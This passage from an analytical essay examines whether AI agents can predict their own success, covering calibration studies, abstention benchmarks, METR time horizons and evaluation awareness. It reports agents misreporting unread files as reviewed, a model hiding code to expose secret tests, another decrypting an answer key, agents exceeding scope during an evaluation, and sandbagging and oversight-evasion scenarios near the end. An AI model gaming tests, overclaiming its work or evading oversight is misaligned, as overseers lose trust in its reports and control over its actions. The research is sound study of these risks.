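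In a side experiment with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini each judged their own patches and the other's. Both had an AUROC of 0.55 on GPT's patches. On Gemini's patches, Gemini scored 0.57 and GPT scored 0.39. Twenty-five tasks are too few to show whether either model has an advantage in judging its own work.

An agent's output can contain signs of failure that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026), a coding agent's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.57 on SWE-bench Verified. A small second model, trained to imitate the agent, reached 0.77 using only the agent's output, and a method with access to the agent's internals reached 0.82. Since a much simpler model could detect signs of failure in the output, they may be ordinary symptoms of an attempt going badly, such as repeated errors, and detecting them may not require a self-model.

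The same study tested using the small model's score to veto attempts that looked likely to fail. This cut the text the agent generated by 14% but lowered its success rate from 49% to 44%. Even with an AUROC of 0.77, the score was wrong often enough that the veto discarded some repairs that would have succeeded.

### Tasks that nobody could complete

Agents are considerably better at recognizing tasks that are impossible for everyone. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with blocked versions of command-line and retail customer-service tasks. In one, the agent has to recover eleven records from a system that only ever held five. In others, the requirements contradict each other, or an obstacle appears only after the agent has started work. The feasible originals served as controls, so an agent could not score well overall by refusing everything.

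An agent built on GPT-5.5 recognized the obstacle in 54 of 64 blocked command-line tasks (84%), but it handled only 26 of the 64 (41%) fully correctly. To do so, it also had to avoid inventing a result, formally abandon the task by writing a file that said so, and give the right reason. Part of the gap could come from runs in which the agent stopped sensibly but didn't complete the formalities. Even so, the agent clearly did not always respond correctly after recognizing that a task couldn't be done.

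This study measures whether the task is feasible, not what the agent itself can do, because any competent agent that counts the records will find five. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues make this distinction themselves.

When the GPT-5.5 agent estimated the probability that a task was feasible, its estimates separated feasible tasks from blocked ones with an AUROC of 0.89 on the command-line tasks, but only 0.63 on the retail tasks. Kaddour's agents achieved 0.51 to 0.64 when estimating their own chances of success. The studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason not to count an agent's skill at spotting impossible tasks as knowledge of its own capabilities.

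Chen, Hayashi and colleagues then kept the model fixed and changed its harness, the instructions and control software around it. An automated search for better harnesses raised fully correct handling from 45% to 94% on the command-line tasks used in the search. With a harness selected only for correct refusals, the retail agent correctly handled 8 of 32 new blocked tasks, no better than with the original harness, and completed 9 of the 32 matching feasible tasks, down from 19. A deployed agent can therefore become much better or worse at stopping without further training, and a comparison of two products may reflect their harnesses as much as their models.

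*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair were identical except for one change that made it wrong to go ahead with one of them, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting evidence. To score on a pair, an agent had to act on the other task and hold back on this one. An agent that always acts or always refuses would score zero, and an agent that decides at random would score at most 25%.

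The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but only 59.1% of those they should have declined. When the obstacle appeared during the work, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had seen it in a tool's output. Some agents cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

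Liu and colleagues conclude that knowing when to hold back is largely independent of skill at the tasks. Within a model, success on one version of a pair correlated at about −0.10 with success on the other. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at holding back, while newer Claude and Gemini models got better at holding back. But eagerness to act raises the score for acting and lowers the score for holding back, so it would produce a negative correlation even if the underlying skills were related. Like the blocked tasks, these pairs test restraint when something is wrong with the task, not when the task is too hard for the agent.

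*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) has a similar limitation despite its title. It removes tools that a task requires and finds that agents frequently carry on without them.

A paired test of self-knowledge would use two feasible repair tasks, one that the agent usually completes and one that it usually fails but that a different agent of similar overall skill usually completes. If both agents could decline tasks, agents that know their own limits should decline different ones. The 676 Python tasks left out of the contract experiment would be a good place to look for such pairs.

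### Models released since mid-2026

The newest models still fail often enough for good self-assessment to be useful. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gives agents chains of coding steps that each build on the agent's earlier code. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of nine models, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but completed only 18.5% of its attempts. On average during the first fifth of the steps, 45% of its attempts had already failed at least one step. An agent that could recognize these attempts early would save most of the work spent on them.

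Results also varied between attempts at the same task. Opus 5.5 solved 31.9% of the tasks at least once in four tries, and on those tasks it succeeded in 58% of its attempts. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 37% of its attempts on the tasks it solved at least once. To predict whether a particular attempt will succeed, an agent would therefore need to know which tasks it can solve and also notice, while working, if that attempt is going wrong.

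*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested how well models judge finished work by having them review patches from 35 coding agents. GPT-6 Sol wrongly accepted 40% of the median agent's failed patches, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each accepted about 66%. GPT-6 Sol was more likely to accept a failed patch if it came from a stronger agent or if few other agents had solved the task. Stronger agents' failures apparently look more convincing. If the same is true when a model reviews its own patches, its confidence after finishing a task could become less reliable as agents improve, but the study tested only reviews of other agents' work.

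Agents also misreport what they have done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had agents review sets of files and compared their final reports with records of which files they had opened. The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap, so more than half of all runs ended in a misleading report. Accurate reporting required no forecast, because the agents could see the record of their own actions. An agent's stated confidence in its work may be unreliable for the same reasons as its reports, regardless of what it knows about its abilities.

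OpenAI has tested whether its models go beyond their assigned scope when a task is difficult or impossible. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog commentary on the model's system card (the safety report published with it), the company built the test after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. The commentary reports that GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards exceeded its scope at a rate of 48.2%, compared with 0.0% for Astra.

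This is a large change in behaviour, but an agent can stay within its scope and still badly misjudge its chances of success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should weigh the results together with evidence that the model can recognize evaluations.

### Why finished products can't show what training did

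All these studies tested models as released, and the developers haven't disclosed enough about the training to connect it with the results. Outsiders don't know how much of the training used outcome reward, how long the tasks were, or whether the developers also rewarded accurate confidence. An agent that forecast its own success well might have learned to do so from any of these, or from pretraining on text about what language models can do.

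Developers also train models to be honest, which affects the same measurements. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes honesty as a core training objective that includes expressing appropriate uncertainty. If Anthropic trained earlier Claude models in a similar way, honesty training could explain the falling overconfidence in Barkan's first experiment, even if training on long tasks contributed nothing. The two kinds of training could also have opposite effects. In the mathematics experiment described earlier, GRPO raised a model's confidence to about 98%, and honesty training might then lower it again. Tests of the finished model would show only the net effect.

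None of the studies included a version of the same model from before outcome training. Comparing an old product with a new one is a poor substitute, because developers change the data, model size and harness at the same time. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) makes a proper comparison on simulated household tasks. It compares an agent trained with rewards for accurate confidence with both the untrained agent and one trained only to state its confidence in the right format. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could tell from its first step which tasks it would fail, but had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Because the rewards targeted confidence directly, the experiment is not evidence of incidental learning, but a test for incidental learning could use the same design.

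The weak forecasts of commercial agents don't refute the incidental-training view either, since that view rests mainly on choices between approaches within a task. In Barkan's and Kaddour's studies, agents estimated their chances of completing whole tasks, but neither study recorded whether an agent changed approach at the right moment. Such forecasts are easy to collect, and *Blind Spots* (2026) does so with one short prompt before each command-line task. To test the choices too, researchers would have to restart the same attempt from the point where the agent could have switched, make some copies continue and others switch, and see which option worked better for that agent.

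## Working out which ability arrives first

Commercial agents can complete far longer tasks than they could in 2024, but most are still bad at predicting their own success. Whether this is evidence against the incidental-training view depends on which ability should appear first if that view is right.

### What each view predicts

Suppose a task has n parts, the agent gets through each with probability q, and every part must succeed. The agent completes the whole task half of the time when qⁿ = 0.5, or

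n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln q

In the earlier example, an agent that knew which of two routes suited it better completed 90% of parts, and an agent that guessed completed 60%. By this formula, the first agent can manage 6.6 parts and the second 1.4.

The incidental-training view holds that agents complete longer tasks partly because they get better at assessing themselves, so discrimination should improve before task length or together with it. The improvement should appear first in the agent's choices, such as when to abandon a repair, because reward depends on them. Its stated estimates might improve later, or never if it doesn't rely on them.

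On the heuristic view, task length can grow by the same amount with no gain in discrimination. If practice raises the success rates of the two routes from 90% and 30% to 95% and 85%, an agent that still picks at random gets through 90% of parts, so it also manages 6.6 parts. Task length should therefore grow while discrimination stays flat, until developers penalize errors of self-assessment, for example by deducting reward for failed attempts. Discrimination should then rise soon after the reward changes, as it did for the model that Damani and colleagues rewarded for accurate confidence.

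However, the practised agent would double its range to 13.5 parts if it also learned which route was better, so ordinary outcome reward continues to reinforce discrimination as agents improve. If discrimination rose late without any change in the reward, incidental training could still be the cause, even though its defenders would have been wrong about the timing.

Self-knowledge may also exist before reinforcement learning begins. Kadavath and colleagues' models learned from labelled examples to predict their own success on trivia questions. Pretraining may therefore supply some of the information, and reinforcement learning may only teach the agent to act on it. If so, a probe should detect the information equally well before and after reinforcement learning, even though the agent's choices reflect it only afterwards.

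*KARL* (2026) describes a similar test for task skills. If reinforcement learning only makes a model more consistent on questions it could already answer, its score on a single attempt should rise, but its best score over many attempts should barely change. After training, the KARL agent solved some held-out questions that it had previously failed. The paper takes this as evidence of new ability, though a model can fail every sampled attempt at a question it is able to answer. With a 1% success rate, it would fail ten attempts in a row about 90% of the time.

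Finally, poor self-assessment might limit how long a task an agent can complete. Suppose an agent misjudges its ability in 1% of a task's parts and makes other errors in 10%, and either kind of error ruins the task. It can then complete 6-part tasks about half the time. If practice reduces only the other errors, cutting them to 1% raises this length to 34 parts, and cutting them to 0.1% raises it to 63. With no other errors at all, it would be 69. Task length would grow quickly, then level off until self-assessment improved.

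| Possibility | Expected order | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental training | Discrimination rises before or with task length, first in choices | Tasks get much longer, but agents choose no better when to switch or stop |
| Heuristics | Task length rises first, and discrimination waits for a price on errors | Agents come to predict themselves better than outsiders can, with no such price |
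| Self-knowledge from pretraining | The information comes first, and its use comes later | Probes find much more of it after reinforcement learning than before |
| A cap on task length | Task length rises, stalls, and resumes when self-assessment improves | Task length keeps growing where mistakes are hidden or final, while self-assessment stays poor |

### Time horizons beside self-assessment

METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, publishes the standard measure of task length. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which mainly cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve relating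 the agent's success rate to human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The curve resembles the earlier formula for ability and difficulty, with human time in place of difficulty and the time horizon in place of ability.

The table lists these horizons alongside the self-assessment results for the same models. The horizons and their confidence intervals come from the results METR (2026) published in January.

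| Model and release date | Time horizon in minutes | Self-assessment result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 5 (3–10) | Became much less overconfident during repairs | Barkan and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 60 (32–106) | Became more overconfident during repairs | Barkan and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 101 (58–170) | Did worse on contracts than every Sonnet model | Barkan and colleagues |
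| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 122 (59–252), older task set | Became more overconfident during repairs | Barkan and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 320 (170–729) | Predicted 64% success before starting and achieved 27%; AUROC 0.64 | Kaddour and colleagues |

The horizon grew more than fivefold in the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The self-assessment results show no clear improvement over the same period, and the model that best corrected its overconfidence had by far the shortest horizon. This looks like the order the heuristic view predicts.

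But the columns are not strictly comparable. The self-assessment results come from short Python contracts, repairs in progress, and a separate agent's forecasts on a harder set of repairs, so we can't tell whether Opus 4.5's AUROC of 0.64 is an improvement on the earlier models. The models also had their reasoning switched off for the contracts. In any case, discrimination can't keep growing as fast as a horizon that doubles repeatedly, because AUROC can't exceed 1.

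The horizons have problems too. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model hadn't changed. Sonnet 4.5 has a value only for the older set. METR had measured human times for 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake, so some values in the table differ from its current ones.

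Most of these results also come from agents' stated estimates rather than their choices. The table is therefore evidence against the idea that training on longer tasks quickly makes agents' forecasts accurate, but it gives little evidence about whether agents have become better at choosing routes.

METR could improve the comparison by asking each agent to estimate its chance of success before each of its six attempts. It would then have to compare tasks of similar length, because an agent that knew only how long tasks take people could predict that it was more likely to succeed at a five-minute task than a ten-hour one. GPT-5's results still varied widely among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, knowing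 its own success rate on every task would give it an AUROC of about 0.94, while knowing only the human times would give it one close to 0.5.

### Newer horizons

Horizons have since grown so long that METR struggles to measure them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The 95% interval is 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't take the exact number literally. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

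METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities in June, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. For example, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. METR (2026) used five tasks related to AI research to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 in September. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

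These results don't extend the table, because neither Barkan's nor Kaddour's study covers the newer models. Other researchers had tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks the models should decline, but METR's tracker listed both among the recent models without a time horizon.

The horizons do bear on whether poor self-assessment limits task length. METR estimated that they doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days for models released since 2024, so there was no sign of a stall. However, METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear, automatically checked goals, so trial and error can largely make up for a lack of self-knowledge. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that progress on real work is much slower. He points to OpenAI's internal tasks, where the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026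 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. Poor self-assessment could explain that slower growth, but so could unclear instructions or the need to work with other people.

### Knowledge of grading grows during training

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating involved reasoning about how METR would grade its work. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, describes how such reasoning increased during one training run. The paper uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that goes beyond the scenario presented in the task. For instance, a model given an impossible coding task reasoned about whether hidden tests would expose its workaround.

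The run was part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and was meant only to improve its capabilities. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI first reported the main result in September 2025. They gave the model alignment evaluations, which test whether it behaves as its developers intend. The share of attempts in which it wrote that it might be in an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had included no such evaluations. That share stayed at zero on capability evaluations, so the model had not begun to suspect an alignment test everywhere. Its broader reasoning about grading and oversight, however, increased on both kinds of evaluation.

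Longer reasoning doesn't explain the change. In a scenario that tempted the model to falsify a log, metagaming became steadily more common while the length of its reasoning stayed about the same. In another scenario, the developers told the model that its score would decide whether they deployed it. Signs of evaluation awareness increased only when a high score would block deployment, which gave the model a reason to underperform.

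Outcome reward plausibly gives an agent a more direct reason to learn about grading than about its own limits. Suppose the login agent's repair passes every visible test. If the agent correctly guesses that a hidden test covers expired passwords, it can fix that case and earn more reward. Such a guess helps even when failure carries no penalty and the agent has no choice of route. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that metagaming may be broadly useful for earning reward, but they don't compare it with capability self-knowledge, so the prediction that agents learn about grading first is an inference.

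The measurements also cover only what the model wrote. Early in training, its writing may have left out some of its knowledge, and its later reasoning was sometimes wrong. A model can recognize an alignment evaluation and still wrongly conclude that following every instruction earns the reward.

Evaluation awareness also has more than one cause. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's head, Hobbhahn, says it seemed to come from capability training in OpenAI's model but, as he understands it, mostly from alignment training in Claude Sonnet 4.5. He suggests that these may be different forms of situational awareness. A model may also suspect that it is being tested but be wrong about other parts of its situation. In one of Apollo's tests, a model from OpenAI's o4-mini series did not believe that a model called o4 or o5 existed, so the team had to rewrite the scenario.

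*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a rare case in which knowledge of its situation affected how an agent tried to solve a problem. On two of 1,266 difficult search problems, after ordinary searching failed, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which evaluation it was in and decrypted the answer key. This required it to notice that its search was failing, but not to forecast its chances of success beforehand.

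### Whether knowing one's situation brings knowledge of one's abilities

In an early test, *MISR* (Fronsdal and Lindner, 2024), agents' self-reasoning lagged behind their other skills. The test gave agents ordinary tasks that were hard or impossible to finish unless they also reasoned about their own setup. In one task, the agent had to solve a long series of problems but could send only a limited number of messages. It could finish if it realized that a settings file in its environment controlled the limit and raised the limit first.

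The strongest models could almost always solve the problems when given them separately, but no model passed the hardest versions of the combined tasks, even with ten attempts. Fronsdal and Lindner attribute this to a lack of self-reasoning. But the strongest models succeeded only about half the time even when told explicitly to change the settings, so difficulty making the change probably explains part of the shortfall. Carefully written prompts improved performance by 5% to 20%, which suggests that the models had some ability they didn't normally use. The study dates from when GPT-4o was a leading model, and OpenAI's later models searched for grading code without any such prompt.

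MISR mostly tests whether an agent understands the system it runs in. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores situational awareness separately from self-awareness and metacognition. It compares 18 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, with a total of 36 engineers, doctoral students and high-school students. The median model beat the best group of people by 8.7% on situational awareness, but the weakest group beat it by 50.6% on self-awareness and 18.1% on metacognition.

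The comparison isolates self-knowledge less well than these figures suggest. Li and colleagues' measure of situational awareness includes drawing causal conclusions from articles and planning how to stack blocks. For the human comparison, they dropped two of the four self-awareness tasks and gave people a fixed score of 100% on recognizing their own writing, so half of the human score wasn't measured. In the remaining task, models and people said whether they knew how to solve a problem they had just answered. A model that always answers yes gets a score equal to its accuracy, so the task partly measures skill. The results still show that a model can do well on one kind of awareness and badly on another, but not which it acquired first.

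Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models predict their own behaviour better when shown records of their past behaviour. With these records, the models' predictions for new conditions had an average correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour. A separate model given the same records reached 0.28. A model may therefore have no advantage over an outsider in predicting itself, even when it knows which model it is and has read its own record.

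Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that better reasoning inevitably deepens an AI's situational awareness, because the same rules of logic apply to facts about the world and facts about itself. They propose five successive levels, starting with the AI recognizing that it is an AI, and then recognizing its context and training. Self-modelling, which includes knowing the limits of its own reasoning, comes last. This order fits the rest of the evidence fairly well, but they did not measure it.

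Their argument also leaves out where an agent gets its facts. If the login agent believes it completes 80% of database repairs, good logic will help it decide which jobs to accept, but won't reveal that the true figure is 30%. To learn that, it needs accurate information about its own results. This may be why the reasoning models in Barkan's study forecast their success no better than the others.

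### What the order means for the threshold argument

According to one argument about AI risk, dangerous dispositions, such as behaving well only when observed, appear only once a model has both situational awareness and long-horizon agency. The model needs situational awareness to know that anyone is watching or training it, and long-horizon agency to follow a plan for long enough to benefit from deception. If this is right, good behaviour in earlier models is weak evidence of how models with both abilities will behave.

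The main question is which parts of situational awareness such a disposition requires. If a model needs only to recognize training and oversight, poor knowledge of its own capabilities won't delay the threshold. The o3 results suggest that this recognition can grow during ordinary capability training. If the model must also judge whether it could carry out a deception, a lag in self-knowledge might delay the disposition, or might only make the agent bad at acting on it.

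That last possibility could be reassuring, as the example of sandbagging, or deliberately scoring below one's true ability, shows. Suppose a model wants to score 50 on a 100-question test and expects to get 80% of the questions it tries right. It would try about 62 and deliberately fail the rest. If its true success rate is 60%, it would score only about 37. Barkan and colleagues argue that the models they tested would undershoot by enough for evaluators to notice. They also think overconfidence limits the current risk from agents that try to evade oversight or acquire resources, because those agents would misjudge which actions they could get away with. Fronsdal and Lindner similarly say that limited self-reasoning may reduce the immediate risk from sophisticated deception.

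But failed attempts can still do harm. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden action whenever it estimates a 90% chance of escaping notice, but its true chance is 60%. Overseers would catch it in 40% of attempts, and it would have only a 0.6% chance of escaping notice ten times in a row. They would have a good chance of discovering the problem early, but the first attempt would still probably succeed. An agent with accurate estimates would hold back in the same situation, so better self-knowledge could also prevent some attempts.

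An agent that misjudges its own abilities can also cause damage without any harmful aim. One with a 12-hour time horizon fails about half of the tasks that would take an expert 12 hours. If it confidently reports success each time, someone may have to review a lot of work to find each fault, and people who trust the reports may build on faulty work or let the agent make irreversible changes. For this reason, Kaddour and colleagues argue against naive reliance on agents' self-assessment and for keeping human oversight, particularly over high-stakes decisions. They add that prompting agents to look for bugs doesn't justify removing that oversight. Fronsdal and Lindner draw a similar conclusion from agents' weak self-reasoning, though they think this weakness makes deception less likely.

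How long a lag lasts depends on its cause. If agents lack self-knowledge because training didn't penalize their errors, developers could end the lag by adding a penalty. They have a commercial reason to do so, since an agent that stops hopeless work early saves money. If agents already have the information from pretraining, a small amount of further training might be enough to end the lag. Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve rapidly in future models. A developer who relies on poor self-assessment as a safeguard should therefore retest it whenever the reward changes, even if the agent's time horizon hasn't grown.
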